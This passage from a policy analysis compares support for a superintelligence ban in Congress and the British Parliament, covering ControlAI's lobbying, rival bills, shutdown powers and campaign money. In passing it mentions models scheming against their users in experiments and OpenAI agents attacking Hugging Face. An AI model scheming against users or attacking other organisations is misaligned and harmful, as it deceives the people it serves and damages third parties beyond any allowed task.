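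They also disagreed about who should act. Sanders had a bill for Congress to pass, but Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said slowing AI down was "going to have to be executive action". He may be right about Congress, but Trump had called the danger a hoax that same week. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", which would have made it harder for a Republican member to appear with him. Curi and Stan name no sitting Republican member of Congress among the speakers.

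### Joint votes and bills

By early December the alliance had produced no joint bill on superintelligence. No Republican had backed the Sanders–Casar ban. Sanders was not a cosponsor of Hawley's testing bill when Blackburn joined it in March 2026, and he is not known to have become one since. Party loyalty alone can't explain their separate AI bills, because Sanders and Hawley introduced a bill together in February 2025 to cap credit card interest at 10%. Hawley's usual partner on AI is Richard Blumenthal, who joined him on testing, personal data and data centres' effect on electricity prices. Hawley and Mark Warner wrote a bill to make companies report the jobs they cut because of AI, an idea from Hawley's 2025 speech.

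Both wings took the same side in only one important vote, the Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state laws in July 2025. Because 99 senators voted that way, the vote is weak evidence of a special bond between Hawley and Sanders. It also came more than a year before the Assembly.

Anna Paulina Luna, a Trump ally who cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, is the best example of a populist Republican joining Democrats on loss of control. But Lieu and Moran wrote the bill, and neither took up the issue as part of an attack on billionaires.

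Even the most popular shared complaint, about electricity bills, has not led to a law. The Ratepayer Protection Act was meant to shield households from the cost of powering data centres, and the House planned to vote on it as early as the day of the Assembly. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had a version in the Senate, and Trump said he would sign it, but it failed there. Husted's office blamed Democrats.

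A data centre moratorium is now the most likely joint project. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for one before Hawley did, and other leading and incoming House Democrats joined in on November 17, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Sanders said after the election that Democrats had "no more excuses". Hawley could not easily cosponsor the existing Sanders bill, which would also require union jobs, federal approval of AI products and a ban on most chip exports. Hawley and Sanders might both support a shorter bill that only stopped construction.

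A moratorium on building data centres would slow the growth of computing power whatever its supporters' reasons, so someone who fears superintelligence might accept Hawley's vote for it. But its supporters would disagree about when to end it. Hawley would lift it once households were safe from higher electricity bills, perhaps because each data centre had built its own power plant. Sanders would want to keep it until the government had made AI safe. Matt Hasan, an economist who opposes a national moratorium, told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability and one prepared to halt construction "are not the same".

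Newsweek's scorecard gives Hawley 2 out of 5 and Sanders 1.3, with low scores for AI sceptics. Their scores are close, but each combines regulation, data centres, jobs, privacy and national security, so a senator could score very low without ever having worried that people might lose control of AI.

### Members who reject these fears

Mike Johnson, the Speaker, is the most powerful member who thinks the warnings are overstated. In September 2026 he told CNN that a moratorium, or even an emergency session to regulate AI, would make America lose the race to China. He had used the same reasoning in June 2025 to support a different moratorium, one on state AI laws. He defended it against Greene as vital to national security, Caldwell (2025) reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

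His argument is strong against a long halt by America alone, but much weaker against compulsory testing or liability, which make up most of what Hawley has asked for. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the winner of the race can't control what it has built.

No Democrat in Congress appears to have dismissed the fears as bluntly as Johnson. Some have shown more interest in winning the AI race, as Ritchie Torres did at the June 2025 hearing, where he neither raised nor denied the possibility that people could lose control of superintelligence. The clearest doubt on the Democratic side came from Nicol Turner Lee, the Democrats' witness that September, who was more worried about fraud, bias and lost jobs than about existential threats.

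## Why fewer members of Congress than British parliamentarians have backed a ban

In early December 2026, Sanders and Casar were still the only members of Congress on record for a permanent ban on superintelligence. In Britain, more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham on September 11 to support a bill to ban it, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI, which also endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act in Washington, had drafted the bill and spent almost two years recruiting politicians to its cause.

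### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to members they had never met and kept writing until somebody answered. García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, described the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. A briefing takes about 45 minutes. She starts by showing the politician a 2023 statement on extinction risk and the list of people who signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei, because a politician has no reason to believe a stranger who claims that AI might kill everyone. She then explains why developers don't fully understand their own models, describes experiments in which models schemed against their users, and cites polls. Finally, she asks for public support and for the name of a colleague who might want a briefing.

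Most of the politicians knew little about AI beyond having tried a chatbot. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Many supporters therefore signed after hearing the argument once, from ControlAI, which wanted their signatures. That is a reason not to treat each signature as strong evidence of conviction. But technology firms had also been lobbying some of the same offices about AI's benefits.

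The four-sentence statement opens by citing Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs who have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

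None of this calls for a ban. A signatory doesn't have to believe that AI could cause extinction, since the first sentence only reports what others have said. The promise in the last sentence comes from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without going against party policy. The supporters listed on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary.

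The list passed 100 names in the week of December 11, 2025, according to The Epoch Times. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), counted more than 110 by January. The latest detailed count, from May 5, 2026, is 125. It consists of 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between MPs and peers, and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In July the Labour MP Alex Sobel put the total at "over 125", so recruitment had slowed.

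The breakdown comes from lgonza and a co-author, who compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns. Their assessment is the most detailed available, but it isn't fully independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclosed that ControlAI supplied data and commented on their draft. They ranked the campaign at or near the top for speed because about three staff members gained 125 supporters in 16 months. That ranking depends on counting peers and regional politicians. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, gained the support of 87 MPs in about a year, whereas ControlAI had 46 or 47 after 16 months. However, the People's Pledge had a famous cause and well-connected leaders, which ControlAI lacked.

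### Its campaign in the United States

When ControlAI began, US Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, according to lgonza and the co-author.

ControlAI started work in Washington in mid-2025 with even fewer people. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 offices, according to the same assessment. By its own count, ControlAI has now given over 100 briefings to members and staff combined, and Americans have sent more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials through its website.

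ControlAI's American request is much bolder than its British statement. It asks Congress to support a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence. It does not support data centre moratoriums, such as Sanders's earlier bill, because they don't address extinction. But its American page has no statement for members to sign and no list of supporters, though ControlAI may have asked members privately. A representative who was worried about superintelligence but unsure about prison terms had no mild public statement to sign.

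Canadian legislators were offered a text that falls between those put to British parliamentarians and members of Congress. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for Canada to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". Several MPs and senators have signed it, one of them on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. A short statement can therefore attract support for prohibition itself if it leaves out penalties.

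### Comparing like with like

Lgonza and a co-author put ControlAI's British support at 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure appears to include 32 supporters from regional legislatures but leave the other members of those legislatures out of the total. The Commons has 650 members and the Lords about 800, so the 93 supporters at Westminster were 6.4% of its members.

Congress has no equivalent list, but some members have sponsored bills to impose the kind of binding regulation sought in the British statement. In the House, there are at least 15 such members: Lieu and the 12 cosponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, plus Jay Obernolte and Celeste Maloy, who backed other frontier AI bills. In the Senate, Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn, Warner, Schatz, Schiff and Sanders have all sponsored or cosponsored binding rules. That makes at least 22 of the 535 members of Congress, or 4.1%. The true figure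 is probably higher, because this count excludes other sponsors, such as Lori Trahan, who may already be among the 12.

Legislators in both countries have also proposed a shutdown power. In March 2026, four months before Lieu and Moran introduced their proposal, Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs cosponsored it.

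| What the politician did | Britain | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a statement on the threat and the need for binding rules | 93 of about 1,450 (6.4%) | No public statement to sign |
| Put their name to binding rules on frontier AI | No comparable count | At least 22 of 535 (4.1%) |
| Sponsored or cosponsored a shutdown power | At most 12 of 650 MPs (1.8%) | 13 of 435 representatives (3.0%) |
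| Backed a ban on superintelligence | More than 70 of about 1,450 (4.8%) | 2 of 535 (0.4%) |

Support for a ban is about 13 times as common among British parliamentarians as among members of Congress. But Congress is slightly ahead of Westminster on shutdown powers and not far behind on binding rules, especially since sponsoring a bill commits a politician to much more than signing a statement does.

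Signatories of the British letter ask Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. They can later say that they agreed with the aim but would have changed the details, which is harder for a cosponsor of a bill. Some members of Congress might sign a similar letter, but nobody is known to have circulated one.

### The British bill and the Sanders–Casar bill

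Sobel introduced his bill on September 8, about two weeks before Sanders and Casar released the text of theirs. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs without government posts a few minutes to argue for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* identifies ControlAI as the bill's author, and the group has published a full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

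| | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's British draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is illegal | A system that exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | A system that could seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| Immediate pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | None |
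| Automated AI research | No separate ban reported | Banned |
| Longest prison term | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for a company | The "corporate death penalty" | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| What happens to the system | Officials supervise its destruction | A court orders its forfeiture and destruction |
| Who is in charge | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary |

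The British definition is narrower because it has no performance test. A machine that outperformed every scientist would be legal if it could not overcome the state. But the definition might already cover a very good hacking agent, because "circumvent" is on the list of things a system must not be able to do to the police.

In other respects the draft goes further than the American bill. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. The Home Secretary would have to make rules on how developers should avoid improving a model at any of these skills, for example by filtering its training data. A developer could face life in prison for deliberately improving a model at one of them, or for letting AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each important stage. The SAFE AI draft in Congress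 would only allow officials to restrict such research.

The 10% limit exceeds £18 million for any company with a turnover above £180 million. The fine would be severe for a large company, up to £10 billion on a turnover of £100 billion, but still milder than closure. The British draft also has no automatic pause, so the Sanders–Casar bill would probably disrupt more work in its first month.

Parts of the draft are unfinished. The clause meant to punish developers for ignoring the Home Secretary's precautions refers to the wrong subsection, so as written it would punish nobody. But the draft is clearly ambitious, and British politicians are endorsing more than a vague idea. The bill they asked Burnham to support is about as strict as the one that only two members of Congress have backed.

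The British bill to ban superintelligent AI has very little chance of becoming law, because bills from individual MPs seldom pass without the government's help, and ministers refused to give it. They were "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The Commons had scheduled the bill's next stage for November 13, but by early December there was no sign that it had voted for the bill.

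### The later start in America

ControlAI started work in Britain more than six months before it started in Washington, which helps explain why it had a British coalition but no American one at the end of 2025. The head start explains much less now, because the American campaign is about 17 months old and the British one won 125 supporters in 16. The American campaign could also tell members that dozens of politicians in another country had already signed, an advantage the British campaign lacked.

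ControlAI's results in Canada make the late start look even less important. Its one employee there met 100 legislators in about nine months. Over a similar period, its 1.2 employees in Washington met 18 members of Congress, or 15 per employee.

A rough calculation suggests how much the small number of briefings could matter. In Britain, about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed the statement after a meeting. The 70 signatures on the September letter equal about three-quarters of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters. If members of Congress had behaved in the same way:

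expected supporters of a ban = 18 members briefed × 0.485 × (70 ÷ 93) ≈ 7

Congress has two supporters of a ban and would need about 26 to match Westminster's share. On these figures, the small number of members ControlAI met accounts for 19 of the 24 missing supporters, and other factors account for the remaining five.

That split is uncertain because the figure of 18 dates from around the spring of 2026, and ControlAI has not published a newer count of members alone. If it has now briefed 40, the formula gives about 15 supporters, and other causes would have to explain more than half of the gap. Some people also probably signed the September letter without having signed the earlier statement. Lack of information was a good explanation in 2025, but it has become a poor one, because by September 2026 a member of Congress could learn about superintelligence without a visit from ControlAI.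 OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, AI company employees were warning of catastrophe on the news, and Sanders had invited every senator to a briefing.

Recruiting supporters before introducing a ban may matter more than the date of its introduction. In Britain, ControlAI spent 21 months recruiting supporters from several parties before Sobel introduced the ban. In Congress, Sanders and Casar published a ban six weeks before an election, with no list of sympathetic members to call on. They are also two of the best-known progressives in the country, which gave Republicans an easy reason not to support their bill.

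### Reaching the member

García Martínez found that MPs typically have three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some peers have none. A campaigner who keeps emailing can therefore reach the politician. A member of the House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff, and senators usually have more. Some of these staff specialise in policy, and a campaigner who asks to see a member of Congress will often get an adviser instead.

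The figures fit this explanation. ControlAI briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members, so in at least 70 offices it apparently never met the member, who decides whether to support a ban. Staff can pass on what they have heard, but they have reason to be careful with an unfamiliar request that sounds extreme. One lobbyist for milder AI rules recalled that mentioning a ban or a pause to congressional staff tended to draw blank stares and end the meeting quickly.

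Messages from the public also seem to have had trouble reaching members of Congress. British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these alone produced between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, 195,000 American messages would have won over about 100 to 200 members. The actual number is far lower, even allowing for the much bolder American request. Congressional offices get so many form emails that staff often just log them by subject, and a member may see only a total.

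Limited access to members is therefore the best-supported explanation for the American campaign's slow progress. It explains less well why members who certainly know about the ban have not backed it. Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran have each worked on loss of control for months or years, and advisers did not keep the subject from them.

### Unelected peers

Members of the House of Lords never face an election, and most can sit for life, so they may make Britain look bolder than it is. Both of Parliament's debates on superintelligence in January 2026 took place in the Lords. Lord Fairfax, who secured the first, feared there might be only five years to act (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). In the second, a speaker recalled that a committee under Baroness Warnock had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos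 alive that long (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, as leading the charge for ControlAI.

Including peers slightly lowered the share of British parliamentarians who had signed the statement by May. The 46 or 47 MPs who had signed were about 7% of the Commons, and a similar number of peers were about 6% of the Lords.

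The September letter is harder to judge because no count of the MPs and peers who signed it has been published. Several of the best-known signatories are peers, including Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. But only three MPs need to support the ban for the Commons to exceed the share in Congress. Sobel and John McDonnell, a Labour MP who signed the letter, are two. The Scottish National Party has no peers, so its signatories at Westminster must be MPs, which brings the total to at least three. The Commons is therefore ahead even on the lowest count, although the margin is unknown.

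Besides adding their own names to the total, peers may have encouraged MPs to sign, since a backbencher takes less of a risk by signing next to a former defence secretary such as Des Browne. Browne (2026) argued for outright prohibition on the ground that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that no one can control. The United States also has many retired officials, but they don't sit in Congress, so their support doesn't add to the number of members backing a ban.

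### The president and the prime minister

Pinsent Masons thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to get far because it conflicted with the agenda of Trump and the Republican majority. This conflict is a good explanation for the bill's poor prospects, and it plausibly also explains why no Republican has endorsed it. Trump had called the danger a hoax, and Republicans who cross him risk a primary challenge.

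It explains very little about Democrats, who have no reason to please him. Two of the roughly 260 Democrats and allied independents in Congress support the ban. That is 0.8%, about a sixth of the British share. A month after the Democrats won the midterms, their victory had brought no new supporters.

More than 70 British parliamentarians have asked for a ban even though their government also opposes it, so executive opposition alone can't explain the difference, but the way each government expresses that opposition may. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards building itself without human control, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and he plans to seek a "Manchester Compact"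 on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham didn't propose a ban. His four principles are control, openness about risks, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Supporting a ban is much harder for a Republican, who would be publicly contradicting Trump about whether the problem exists, than for a Labour MP, who disagrees with Burnham about the remedy. Burnham's speech came too late to explain the September letter, but his government had never called the danger a hoax.

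### The home of the companies, and China

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so an American ban would stop most of the world's leading work on superintelligence, at great expense to investors and possibly to the wider economy. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind most, as it is headquartered in London. ControlAI's draft does not cover work done wholly abroad, so the American laboratories could mostly carry on. British politicians can therefore vote for a ban knowing that it would cost their constituents little.

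The AI companies' location in the United States probably matters, but the evidence for this is thin. Californians such as Lieu, Schiff, Sara Jacobs and George Whitesides have been among the most active members on frontier AI, though they should be the most reluctant to regulate the companies if location were decisive. None of them has backed a ban, but almost no other members have either, and the two supporters, from Vermont and Texas, are too few to show a regional pattern. Canada fits the explanation better, because it has no company in the same class as OpenAI and its politicians have signed a text that calls for prohibition.

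Members of Congress also often argue that America would lose its lead over China if it stopped, as Joni Ernst did at the September hearing on rogue AI. Britain has no such lead, so a British politician can ask for what the September letter calls "a coalition of the willing" and expect Washington and Beijing to do the hard bargaining.

There is better evidence for the explanation about China than for the one about company headquarters, because members of Congress give China as their reason. It also accounts for members like Ro Khanna, who takes the danger seriously but wants an agreement with China on inspections and standards. However, members who would oppose regulation anyway may cite China because it is convenient. The explanation also doesn't account for why members who worry about China haven't proposed a ban that would take effect only if Beijing agreed to one. Congress could already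 write such a bill, and members who accepted it would show that China had been their real objection.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors can spend without limit on American elections through independent campaign groups. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A member of Congress who endorsed a ban would have to expect such a group to run advertisements against them. British law sets low limits on spending by candidates and outside groups, and peers don't need to campaign.

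Supporters of AI safety also fund political groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. But Anthropic is trying to build very powerful AI, and the group campaigns for regulation, not prohibition. Such funding may protect a member who sponsors a testing bill, though it offers much less protection to one who wants to outlaw the technology Anthropic is trying to build.

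Industry has also lobbied hard in Britain, but it has mostly focused on ministers rather than Parliament. Lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Lgonza and the co-author rightly caution that ministers are supposed to meet companies, and that ControlAI was concentrating on ordinary members of Parliament. The pattern may still help explain why a ban has so many supporters outside the British government but none among those who run it.

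Nobody has shown that fear of campaign spending kept any particular member of Congress from backing the Sanders–Casar bill. The dozens of members leaving in January offer a partial test, because many of them will never need another donation or another endorsement from Trump. Two of them, Thom Tillis and Thomas Massie, have felt free to reject Trump's word "hoax" and to accuse Congress of serving its donors, but none of the departing members has publicly supported the ban. In Britain, 15 former ministers signed the September letter, so politicians near the end of their careers can be willing to support a ban. If money were the main thing holding Congress back, at least a few of its departing members should have done so too.
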